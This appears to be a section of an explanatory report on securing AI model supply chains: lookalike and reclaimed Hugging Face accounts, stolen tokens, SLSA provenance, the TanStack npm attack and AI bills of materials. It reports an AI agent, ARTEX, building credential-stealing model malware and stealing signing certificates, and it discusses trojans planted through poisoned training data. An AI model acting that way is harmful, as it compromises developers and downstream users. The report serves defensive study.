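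The fake Llama model of November 2026 is a harder case for account verification. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog attributed the attack to ARTEX, an AI agent built for breaking into computer systems and directed by an unidentified person. On 24 November a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which contained malicious loading code for stealing passwords and keys. The code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the agent's own machine, and exposed the agent's secrets. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a "Mistral" model that had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it.

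This attacker didn't pretend to be Meta, but used the word "tuned" to suggest that a hobbyist had adapted Meta's Llama model. Many genuine adaptations come from accounts with no badge, and a user wouldn't have known which signing identity to expect from a stranger. The hub's power to remove files did work here. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

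### When an account name changes hands

Checking the name carefully also fails if the name has a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) described this problem in *Model Namespace Reuse*, written for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anybody could register its name. Programs usually fetch a model by account name and model name, so an attacker who recreated both would receive requests meant for the old organisation.

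If the organisation deletes its account, downloads fail for a while and someone may investigate. A company takeover is more dangerous. The old organisation transfers its models to the new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names, and downloads keep working. The organisation then deletes its old account. An attacker who registers the old name breaks the redirect, and programs start receiving the attacker's model with no interruption to alert anyone.

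Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers, and gained access to the environments where each service ran the models. Vertex AI marked such models with a green tick, which meant only that Google had confirmed they would run on its platform. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

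After Saraf and Balassiano's report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing publishers and blocked their deployment. In September 2025 the two still considered the problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

A badge doesn't help here because the program never reads the page that displays it. The researchers advise users to "pin" a model, which means requesting one exact commit by its identifier. The identifier is a digest that depends on the files and their history, so an altered model would have a different one and the request would fail. Pinning protects users even if they don't know who owns the account, but they must first choose a good version, and they will receive no fixes until they choose another.

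Checking a signature against the old organisation's identity would also stop the attack, because the new owner of the name doesn't have the old key. But if a hub issued signing identities itself, as in OpenSSF's prototype at Kaggle, and based them on reusable account names, the new owner could obtain the old organisation's identity along with its name. A hub that issues signing identities needs to retire old names permanently or base identities on a permanent account number.

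### When the account or the hub is compromised

An attacker can take over the genuine account instead of creating a lookalike, and doesn't need the password to do it. Developers use access tokens, long secret strings that let a program act for an account, and a token with write permission is enough to upload files. The malware that JFrog analysed contained a token and used it to post stolen data to the attacker's own repository. A thief who stole a token with write permission from Lapwing's developer could use it to replace Lapwing's files.

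Attackers might get such tokens from malware like that in the fake privacy filter, which collected saved passwords, login tokens and browser cookies. HiddenLayer warned victims that stolen cookies can bypass the second proof of identity that many sites require at login. Hugging Face lets organisations require that second proof from all members, which makes a stolen password much less useful but does little against a stolen token. One employee who tries a popular model at work could therefore give attackers control of the employer's account. The account would keep its badge, because the organisation would still own its domain.

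The commit marks would offer a small clue, because a thief with only a write token would make unsigned commits in a repository where the others were signed. But a thief in full control of the account could probably upload a new public key and get the "Verified" mark too.

A break-in at the hub is worse, because the hub serves every page where a user might see a warning. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began when a malicious dataset ran code on a server that processes datasets. Hugging Face reported that the intruder then collected credentials for its cloud systems and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later disclosed that its models were involved. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. If the intruder had reached the stored models and the website's database, they could have changed a model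 and the digest on its page while leaving the badge and download count as they were.

A producer's signature removes the need to trust the hub if the user learned the expected signer from outside the hub, as with the address IBM publishes for its Granite models. A dishonest hub can delete the signature or refuse to serve the files, but it can't make an altered model pass verification. The user still has to trust the hub if it issues the login used for signing, as in the Kaggle prototype, or supplies the certificate, as in NVIDIA's instructions for NGC.

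The table covers a case in which an attacker offers an altered copy of Lapwing to a user who learned the developer's signing address from the developer's own website.

| What the attacker controls | Organisation badge | Mark on the new commit | Check against the developer's signing identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookalike account | Almost certainly none | "Verified" if the impostor signs | Fail |
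| A write token for the developer's account | Still there | None | Fail |
| The hub's servers | Whatever the attacker chooses | Whatever the attacker chooses | Fail |
| A write token and the developer's signing login | Still there | None | Pass |

In the last row, the attacker defeats the signature by stealing the producer's means of signing. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports research by the security company Check Point on criminals who use ARTEX to steal both. The signing login alone wouldn't be enough, since the thief would also need a way to get the altered files to users, most obviously the hub account. A developer who keeps the two logins apart forces an attacker to steal them separately. If the developer signs and uploads Lapwing from the same laptop, malware on that laptop can take both.

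## Provenance attestations: the case for recording how a model was made

A thief with the developer's upload token and signing login can replace Lapwing with an altered copy that passes a signature check. But the thief probably altered the weights outside the developer's training system. If that system signs a record for every genuine release of Lapwing, the thief's copy won't have one, and a user who requires the record will reject the copy.

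A provenance attestation is a record of how a model was made. The main specification for such records is OpenSSF's SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which was designed for ordinary software. Version 1.2 has one set of levels for builds and another for source code.

### The build levels

In SLSA's model, a developer starts a build on a platform and chooses its settings, such as which code to use. The platform's control software, which the developer does not control, prepares an environment, runs the developer's steps inside it and, from Level 2 up, writes the provenance. The levels grade how hard it would be to produce a false record.

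| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the build ran, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform that writes and signs the record | Changes to the file or the record after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, thieves with stolen credentials or other customers of the platform |

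According to the specification, an L1 record is "trivial to bypass or forge". Forging an L2 record takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy, so L2 mainly deters people who could lose their job or face legal action. To forge an L3 record, an attacker has to exploit a vulnerability that most adversaries could not.

Under the L3 isolation rules, a build must not be able to access the platform's secrets, affect another build running at the same time, or leave anything behind that affects a later one. It also must not be able to put false entries into a cache, which stores files that later builds reuse to save time.

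L3 doesn't protect users against the platform's staff. A package's level also doesn't depend on the levels of its components, so a fine-tuned model could have L3 provenance even if its base model has none.

### The source levels

The source track, new in version 1.2, grades how a project manages changes to its code. Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git. At Level 2, the system preserves the full history and issues a signed record of who made each change and when. At Level 3, it also continuously enforces the project's own rules, such as requiring tests to pass before a change is merged. Level 4 requires two trusted people to review every change to the protected branches.

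For Lapwing, Level 4 would make it harder for a single dishonest employee to add a line to the training script that mixes in examples of a trigger. Reviewers can read a changed line of code, but they can't read two million documents added to the training data, even if the system displays them all.

### A provenance statement for a fine-tuning run

Suppose Lapwing's developer wants a version for hospitals and makes it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The developer rents a hosted training platform for the job. In SLSA's format, the record is an in-toto statement, like the one inside a model signature, but with a much fuller predicate. Written out in words, with invented details, the platform's statement might be:

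- **Subject:** the file lapwing-clinic.safetensors, whose SHA-256 digest begins 9c07e1.
- **Build type:** a fine-tuning job, as defined in version 2 of the platform's documentation.
- **External parameters:** the main branch of the developer's training repository, and the configuration file clinic.yaml within it.
- **Resolved dependencies:** commit 7d1f3a of that repository; the original Lapwing weights (digest 41b8c2); 80,000 medical conversations (digest e55d09); 5,000 examples of requests to refuse (digest 0a9f77); and the training software (digest c318be).
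- **Builder:** the hosted fine-tuning service at train.example, running in isolated mode.
- **Run details:** job 20417, which started at 09:12 on 3 March 2026 and finished at 02:40 the next day.

The platform signs all of this with its own key. Whoever started the job chooses the external parameters, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and expects users to check them. The builder's identity represents everything the user must trust to believe the record, including the platform's hardware, software and employees. The main branch changes over time, so the dependencies also include the exact commit that the platform found there. That commit also fixes the settings in the configuration file, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

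*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a longer list for training runs, adding the random seeds, the type of chip and its drivers, a checksum of the training logs, and the policy for sampling the data. The sampling policy matters because a dataset's digest doesn't show whether the job skipped or repeated examples.

Even at L3, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing dependencies, a weakness that is more serious for models than for software. Much of an ordinary program's behaviour comes from its source code, which the external parameters identify, but nearly all of a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from the base weights and the data, which are in the dependency list. Lapwing's training script could download a third dataset halfway through the job, and the record could omit it and still meet L3. Cutting the job off from the network once it has its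 declared inputs would close this gap, and SLSA lists something similar among its ideas for a future Level 4.

### What provenance adds to a signature

A user, or the user's software, checks provenance in two steps. The first is to confirm that the platform's signature is valid, the digest in the record matches the file, and the platform is on the user's list of trusted builders. The second is to check that the record shows the repository, build type and parameters the user expected. SLSA recommends rejecting a file if the record contains a parameter the user doesn't recognise. Checking the dependencies is optional.

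The advocates' case depends on the second step. A signature identifies who vouches for a file, and provenance also lets the user reject a file that the right person has vouched for if it came from an unexpected process or inputs.

The thief with two stolen logins is an example of an unexpected process. SLSA cites a similar real case at Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, where an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that users downloaded from. Provenance would have shown that the file hadn't come from the expected build.

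Unexpected inputs can come from an honest mistake. Suppose an employee of the developer downloads the base model from a lookalike account such as the one in the PoisonGPT experiment, fine-tunes it and signs the result. The signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. But the provenance lists the digest of the lookalike's weights, so anyone who compares it with the real base model's digest will see that they differ.

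The SLSA specification also argues that it is easier to examine a few build platforms closely than to vet the thousands of people who can upload to a software registry, any of whom can make mistakes, lose a password or turn dishonest. Computers can then check that each file came from one of those platforms. The same argument should work for a hub with millions of models, provided that most training happens on a modest number of platforms.

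The difficult part is knowing what the provenance record should contain. Users could rely on a statement from the developer, which must reach them by a route an attacker can't alter. Or they could accept the first version of a package and check each later version's record for changes. This suits software because the source repository and build platform rarely change. But each legitimate release of a model may use new data, so comparing datasets could raise a false alarm each time.

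### Why training is unlike a software build

SLSA's definitions cover any kind of file, so a developer can issue SLSA provenance for a model, but few do. In an October 2026 talk at an OpenSSF event, Sun and Evans (2026) of Dell described AI models as still outside frameworks such as SLSA. They listed four gaps: scattered records of where models and data came from, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and pipeline histories that someone could alter without leaving evidence.

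Recording provenance is harder for large models partly because training can take months, while a software build often takes minutes. Machines fail, and engineers restart the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained weights. They may also log in and change settings during the run. L3 allows outside influence on a running build only if the record captures it, so if an engineer lowers the learning rate in the third week, the provenance must include that change. A developer could treat each stretch between restarts as a separate build, with the last checkpoint as an input. The user would then have to check a chain of records, perhaps dozens of them.

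Large developers also tend to train on their own computers. SLSA allows a platform that serves a single project, but the developer is then vouching for its own conduct. The record still helps against an outside thief who can't reach the training system, but it does little for a user who doubts the developer.

Training data is often private because it contains personal information, licensed text or trade secrets. A developer can publish the digest of a private dataset, which commits the developer to one exact version, but outsiders still can't inspect the data. SLSA acknowledges that it has no solution to malicious producers of closed-source software, whereas open source at least forces malicious code into public view. A model with published weights and private training data is closed-source in this respect, because the data that shaped its behaviour is hidden.

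Finally, training runs usually don't repeat exactly. Some software projects have "reproducible" builds, in which the same inputs always give the same file, bit for bit, so an independent party can repeat the build and compare digests. During training, the chips add up huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the order affects rounding. In a computer's standard high-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Over thousands of training steps such differences grow, so two honest runs end with different weights and digests, and a mismatch would prove nothing. Quantisation is shorter and more repeatable, so outsiders have a better chance of reproducing it.

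SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds, so a training platform can meet its levels without them. But outsiders then lack the most direct way to catch a platform that signs false records.

### Proposals for training records

Tan and colleagues focus on how a company should use the records. They propose a checkpoint, called a promotion gate, between the outside world and the company's own systems. The developer signs claims about the training run with Sigstore and ties them to the model's digest. When a model arrives, the gate checks the signatures and claims, bans unsafe file formats, scans for malicious code and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. A model without trustworthy provenance goes into quarantine.

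The gate is useful because it gives someone a reason to look at the evidence. SLSA itself warns that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". Tan and colleagues haven't yet tested the idea. Their four-page position paper describes an evaluation but leaves it for later work, and they acknowledge that subtle trojans can pass integrity checks and static scans.

Sharif (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual on 31 March 2026. The draft's "Standards Track" label gives the status he intended for it. It is not an IETF standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

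Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements covering the training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment on a server and each output. Each statement contains the digest of the one before, so an auditor could trace a single output back to the training data.

For the data, the developer computes a digest of every document and combines the digests into a Merkle tree, the structure that Sigstore's log uses. The developer signs only the top digest. The developer can keep the documents private and still prove later that a particular document was among them, using the same kind of proof that shows an entry is in the log.

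Such a proof would help a copyright owner or an auditor who already has a specific document to check. It is much less useful against trojans, because the user wants to know that the collection contains no poisoned documents, and the developer can show that only by disclosing the whole collection. Sharif's example includes a field for the results of screening the data for poison, with zero documents flagged, but the user would have to trust the developer that this result is accurate.

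Even an unbroken chain of signed statements doesn't prove that training on the listed data produced the weights. The developer signs both the statement about the data and the statement about the weights, which contains a digest of the first. A developer could sign a list of clean documents, train on something else and still publish a chain in which every signature is valid.

Sun and Evans combine existing tools. They use SLSA and Sigstore for the model files, a separate tool for tracking where data came from, and remote attestation, in which a computer sends signed evidence of its own state, for the training environment. They report that the combined system detected pipeline stages that were unverified or out of order. These checks cover the process around training, and Sun and Evans don't claim that the system detects trojans.

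### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published malicious software with genuine provenance. The target was TanStack, an open-source project whose JavaScript libraries for building websites are distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to the security company Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, one affected library had more than 12 million downloads a week.

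OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official advisory in a public vulnerability database, describes an attack that published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two per package, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Installing one ran a program that collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys. The program then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware.

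The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. It also reached companies that only used the libraries, such as Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana's *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* dates the attack on the company to the same day. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

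TanStack releases its packages through an automated process on GitHub's servers. The day before the attack, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside account. One of the project's automated jobs ran the proposed code, which left altered files in a cache that the release process also used. When the maintainers accepted unrelated changes the next day, the release process loaded those files. The attacker's code then took the short-lived login token that identifies the release process and published the malicious versions directly. The attacker didn't steal TanStack's npm passwords or change the release instructions.

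InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports that outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no internal alert, and admitted that it could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests.

Every malicious package had a provenance attestation with a valid signature. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), a report for the security company StepSecurity, reproduces one. The attestation correctly lists TanStack's repository, the release process on the main branch and a machine run by GitHub. A user who compared each field with the expected value would have found no discrepancy.

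### Which level the provenance had reached

The packages' provenance attestations were valid, but according to the SLSA project's analysis, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2. Kurmi had written on the day of the attack that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and Infosecurity Magazine repeated this. The attack broke three of the L3 isolation rules, because one job poisoned another's cache, influenced a later build and reached the identity used for signing. The project concludes that a platform meeting L3 would have stopped this route.

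A provenance statement names the build platform but doesn't contain a reliable grade for it. The user's software looks up how far to trust that platform. SLSA's specification gives the example of a builder that claims L3 but that a cautious user accepts only at L2. A valid signature shows who wrote the record, but someone still has to examine the platform to determine its level.

The SLSA project's conclusion is sound, even though the project has an interest in defending its own specification, because the attack depended on a poisoned cache, which L3 forbids. The conclusion is also narrow, since the project accepts that SLSA doesn't cover the setting that let a stranger's code run and that attackers can use that setting for other thefts. On GitHub, developers currently reach L3 by running their builds through a shared set of instructions instead of their own, so users must trust whoever controls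 those instructions.

### What policy and rebuilding can add

According to the project, requiring the expected builder as well as valid provenance would not have helped, because the malicious packages came from that builder. Monitoring would have helped, because both runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", and an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. Standard SLSA tools don't check for this, and malware that didn't break the tests would have avoided the alert.

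Users can also require records from the source track, which help when an attacker gets malicious code into the official repository. In this case the repository was clean, so its records would presumably have been in order too. Signed results of vulnerability scans and code reviews give users further information. Few organisations can check all of this for every component they use, so SLSA lets a trusted verifier check it for them and publish a single signed summary.

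Users get stronger protection when an independent party rebuilds the package from the same source on its own machines and publishes the result. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have affected the rebuilt package, so people who downloaded it would have been safe from this attack. If the build is reproducible, comparing the rebuilt package with TanStack's would also have exposed the malicious one.

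The isolation rules work well for models. Training pipelines often cache a copy of the dataset already split into tokens, so that later runs can skip that work. If another job can modify this copy, an attacker could add trojan examples to it, and Lapwing's provenance would still list the digest of the clean original. A platform that enforced L3's cache rule would prevent this. Rebuilding is impractical for models, because repeating a training run can cost as much as the first one and wouldn't produce the same weights.

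According to the project, once an attacker's code runs within a trusted process during the build, "no amount of policy on the resulting attestation recovers from that".

### What valid provenance establishes about a model

If the provenance of the hospital version of Lapwing passes every check and the platform really meets L3, the user has good evidence that a particular job on that platform produced this exact file from the expected repository and settings. If the record lists the base model and datasets, the user also knows some, though perhaps not all, of what the job fetched. A thief who edits the weights on a laptop can't produce such a record without breaking into the platform or the repository.

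The record doesn't show that the job did any training. L3 places no requirements on the developer's own steps, so a job that downloaded finished weights and saved them under a new name could get valid provenance. SLSA allows the developer's steps to report the digest of the output. To find out what the job did, someone has to read the code at the recorded commit.

The user also has to trust the platform's operator, because L3 assumes that the operator is honest and competent. Hardware that signs a record of the computation it ran might reduce this dependence. The user must trust the suppliers of the base model and the datasets too, whose work may come with no provenance of its own, and whoever told the user which repository and platform to expect.

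Above all, the user has to trust the developer, who wrote the training code and chose the data. If the developer hid trigger examples among the 80,000 medical conversations, the platform would still record the dataset's digest correctly and sign an accurate attestation, even though the model had a trojan. SLSA's specification explicitly excludes organisations that make malicious software on purpose from its scope, though SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation the user already trusts.

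## AI bills of materials: the case for listing what went into a model

The provenance record for the hospital version of Lapwing covers one job on one platform. A hospital that buys a note-taking system built on the model also depends on parts from elsewhere, such as the original Lapwing, a database of medical terms and the software libraries that run the system. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) lists all these parts. The training platform writes the provenance record, but the publisher usually writes the AI BOM.

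### From software to AI

A bill of materials lists the parts and sub-assemblies of a manufactured product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, the components inside those components, and where each came from. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) formalised the SBOM in 2018, according to *TAIBOM* (2025), a paper on trust in AI systems.

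In 2021 the NTIA published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner bodies replaced that document on 29 July 2026 with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The new version adds each component's digest and licence, and a signature by whoever wrote the list.

These rules fit ordinary software better than models. They allow an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code, and nearly all the bytes in a model release are weights. A list of Lapwing's Python libraries would also omit its training data, which influences its answers far more than the libraries do. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues that an AI system's behaviour depends on its settings, the environment it runs in and the history of its data, so an inventory has to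 record these too. CISA accepts that AI software may need extra fields but doesn't define any.

### The advocates' case

The strongest reason to list what went into a model is that it speeds up the response when something goes wrong. Suppose researchers discover that someone has poisoned a public dataset of medical conversations, and a hospital group runs forty AI tools from a dozen vendors. Without AI BOMs, its staff have to write to every vendor and wait for replies. With the AI BOMs in a database, they can search for the dataset's name or digest and switch off the affected tools the same morning. The law firm Morgan Lewis makes this argument for compromised models and tainted datasets in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also gives faster response as a main benefit in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial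 intelligence* (2026).

CISA adds that if a component with a newly reported flaw isn't on the list, an organisation should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect it. Ruling systems out this way may save more work than finding the affected ones, because most newly reported flaws don't affect most systems. But it only works if the list is complete. If Lapwing's developer forgot to list a dataset, the hospital's search would give the same result as if the developer had never used it. CISA therefore asks authors to state when they don't know information and when they are withholding it.

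Ordinary software also has a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each disclosed flaw a number that scanners can match against an SBOM. Somebody has to find the flaw first. Likewise, somebody has to discover that a dataset is poisoned before an AI BOM can help the hospital act on it.

The second use is checking licences. A vendor that builds a product on the hospital version of Lapwing needs permission to use and change the model, and the base model and datasets may have their own conditions. If the list gives every part's licence, software can flag conflicts before lawyers get involved. CISA warns that licence information can be wrong or fraudulent, which could leave a company without the rights it thought it had.

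Lists can also help with procurement. A buyer has the most leverage before it signs a contract, and a standard set of fields lets it ask every vendor the same questions. Morgan Lewis suggests that buyers ask where a vendor's models and datasets came from, and consider contracts that require a new list whenever a model or dataset changes.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has built a free generator that takes a Hugging Face model's name and writes an AI BOM from its public page. The page often already has this information, but scattered across the model card, the configuration and various links. Putting it in standard fields makes it searchable and shows what the publisher hasn't provided.

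### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group set out the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2025. On 12 May 2026 it followed with *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which lists 50 fields in seven "clusters". The cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries published the second document in collaboration with the European Commission, and Italy and Germany led the work.

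| Cluster | Number of fields | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list's author, date and version, the tool that made it, and the author's signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's components and producer, and how data moves between the parts |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, digest, origins, training methods and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Name, content, digest, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
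| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, and links to security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

The agencies state that the guidance creates no requirements, standards or legislation, and they expect to revise it. They intend it to supplement the general SBOM, so an AI vendor would still list its ordinary software.

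Four of the 50 fields directly concern integrity: the author's signature, the model's digest, the name of the hash function that produced it, and the dataset's digest. The model digest is loosely defined. The agencies' example is a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a publisher could argue that a digest of the configuration file alone fills the field. An author who has no access to the file should mark the digest as unknown.

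Several other fields concern provenance. The model description covers lineage, meaning the earlier model that the publisher fine-tuned to make this one. The dependency relationship records whether one component contains another or largely derives from it. Dataset provenance covers where the data came from, how it was collected, and who cleaned and labelled it. The generation context records whether the list was made before, during or after the build.

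The field for training methods is less useful to software, because the agencies' example entry is a link to documents such as a model card. A program that reads Lapwing's AI BOM might find only a web address in that field.

Publishers can use some security fields to mention that they screened their training data or to report a score for resistance to manipulation, but no field specifically covers whether anyone has tested the model for trojans. The agencies also considered a field for how much an AI system can decide on its own, which they thought could help in judging the damage from a compromise. They left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety requirements.

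The agencies write that an AI BOM alone cannot make the supply chain more secure, and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools.

### How CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model

The G7 agencies left the choice of file format open. CISA names two formats in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and is an ISO standard, while CycloneDX comes from OWASP and is a standard of the industry body Ecma. The paper finds that their core capabilities are comparable and that organisations usually choose according to their own priorities. The ISO standard dates from 2021, before SPDX 3.0 added fields for AI.

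CycloneDX treats a model as a component, like a software library, with the type "machine-learning-model". The component can include a model card with fields for the model's architecture, test results and limitations. The card can describe the training datasets itself or point to separate components of the type "data". A fine-tuned model can also have a "pedigree" that lists its ancestors.

In SPDX 3.0, a model is an "AI package" and each dataset is a "dataset package" with its own fields, such as how its creators collected the data and any known bias. Separate relationship statements connect the packages. For example, these could record that lapwing-clinic descends from Lapwing, and that the developer trained it on the medical conversations and tested it on another dataset.

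SPDX suits the hospital group's search slightly better, because its relationships distinguish training data from test data, and a poisoned test set can't plant a trojan. A program searching CycloneDX files has to look for datasets in two places. But both formats can hold a digest for the model and for each dataset, so a search by digest works with either. Neither format provides a way to check whether an entry is true.

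### An entry for a fine-tuned model

The table gives a shortened AI BOM for the hospital version of Lapwing, in words instead of code, with invented details. A user can test some fields with the released files. Only the publisher could confirm others, from its own training logs. A bare declaration is a judgement or a claim taken from someone else, and no file or log would show whether it is true.

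| Field | Entry | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model digest | SHA-256, begins 9c07e1 | The user |
| Size and architecture | 7 billion weights, transformer | The user |
| Producer | Lapwing's developer | The user, if the developer signed the list |
| Security test | Resisted 94% of attacks in a public benchmark | The user, by running the benchmark |
| Base model | Lapwing, digest begins 41b8c2 | Only the publisher |
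| Training dataset | 80,000 medical conversations, private, digest begins e55d09 | Only the publisher |
| Training dataset | 5,000 requests to refuse, public, digest begins 0a9f77 | Only the publisher |
| Source of the conversations | A data supplier's partner clinics, with names removed | Bare declaration |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Bare declaration |
| Intended use | Drafting clinical notes | Bare declaration |

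An AI BOM mainly adds to a signature information about what went into the model, but users can check almost none of that information. The fields they can check describe the finished model.

A user can download the public dataset and confirm that its digest begins 0a9f77, but the training job may still have used something else. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a user with the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model could compare them and see that the models are related. But the comparison might not distinguish the real Lapwing from a lookalike with one altered fact, as in the PoisonGPT experiment.

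The listed source of the conversations is an unverified claim even if the developer is honest, because the developer bought the data and is repeating what the supplier told it. The licence also depends on other people, since the developer can grant rights only in what it owns or has permission to pass on.

Someone who receives an ordinary SBOM can also check it with binary analysis tools, which CISA suggests using to find components that the author left out. *TAIBOM* explains that these tools search a finished program for embedded metadata, pieces of text and features typical of a programming language. A software library often leaves recognisable traces in the program that contains it. No comparable tool can recover a list of datasets from 7 billion weights, so a false or missing dataset entry is much harder for an outsider to catch.

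### Unsigned, signed and generated lists

If an AI BOM is unsigned, anyone who can change Lapwing's page on the hub can also change the list, and users can't tell who wrote it. The list is still useful for record-keeping where deception isn't a concern, such as finding out which of a company's own products contain a particular model.

A signature on the list works like a signature on the model's files. According to CISA, it assures recipients that they have the list as the author created it. It doesn't show that the list is accurate and complete, which CISA leaves outside its minimum elements. The list also needs a digest of the weights, because without one an attacker could copy a valid signed list and place it beside an altered model.

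The organisation that signs a list may not be the model's producer. The G7 agencies use separate fields for the list's author and the model's producer, because one organisation can write a list for another's product. A company that runs OWASP's generator on Lapwing knows only what the developer has put on Hugging Face, so its signature would show that it ran the tool but nothing about how the model was trained.

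A tool can also generate the list during training. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman of the University of Alabama describe one, *AIBoMGen* (2026), in their study of AI BOMs on Hugging Face. AIBoMGen records the datasets, the model's metadata and details of the training environment, computes digests, and produces a signed list with in-toto attestations.

Generating the list with a tool protects against honest mistakes, as provenance does. If the employee who fine-tuned a lookalike of Lapwing wrote the list by hand, they would name the real Lapwing, but the tool would record the lookalike's digest.

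A generated list also has the weaknesses of a provenance record. A developer who controls the machine can feed the tool false information, so some researchers propose running the tool inside secure hardware. Even an accurate list can include a poisoned dataset.

*AIGen* (2026) fills in an SPDX list from the records that a team's training software already keeps, and uses a language model to write part of it. This saves engineers work, but a language model can write plausible but false sentences, so readers need to know which entries came directly from the records. The G7 fields for the tool's name and the generation context help a little, although the list's author fills those in too.

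### A study of 97,940 models

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much of an AI BOM can be filled in from what publishers put on Hugging Face. They collected records of 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each of these, they used OWASP's generator to produce a CycloneDX file and a completeness score out of 100.

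The generator sorts its fields into five categories, each with a weight. For each category it divides the number of fields present by the total number of fields and multiplies the result by the weight. It then adds up the five results and multiplies the sum by a penalty factor:

score = (sum over categories of fields present ÷ total fields × weight) × penalty factor

Two or three missing "critical" fields lower the score by 10%, and four or more lower it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields lower it by another 5%. The table shows the average coverage of each category and the points that coverage earns before penalties.

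| Category | Weight | Average coverage | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic information about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

These add up to 57.00, and penalties reduced the average score to 54.31. The lowest score was 46.60 and the highest 68.70.

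The four required fields are the name of the format, its version, a serial number and the version of the list. The generator can supply all of them itself, so the full marks for these fields give a user no information about the models. They also mean that the scale starts well above zero. A model with the lowest observed coverage in every category would get 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5% penalty, which is the lowest score in the study. The average model scored less than eight points above that.

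The individual fields are more informative than the total. The lists included a licence for 71,640 models (73.14%) and at least one dataset for 38,542 (39.35%). They included known limitations for 16.74% and a safety risk assessment for 9.76%. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The dataset figure weakens the case for fast searches. If researchers searched all 97,940 lists for a poisoned dataset, they could find a match only among the 38,542 that name any dataset. The search could not show whether the models behind the other 59,398 lists had used it. Dataset information was available for 64.93% of models whose publishers linked to a research paper, compared with 35.35% of the rest.

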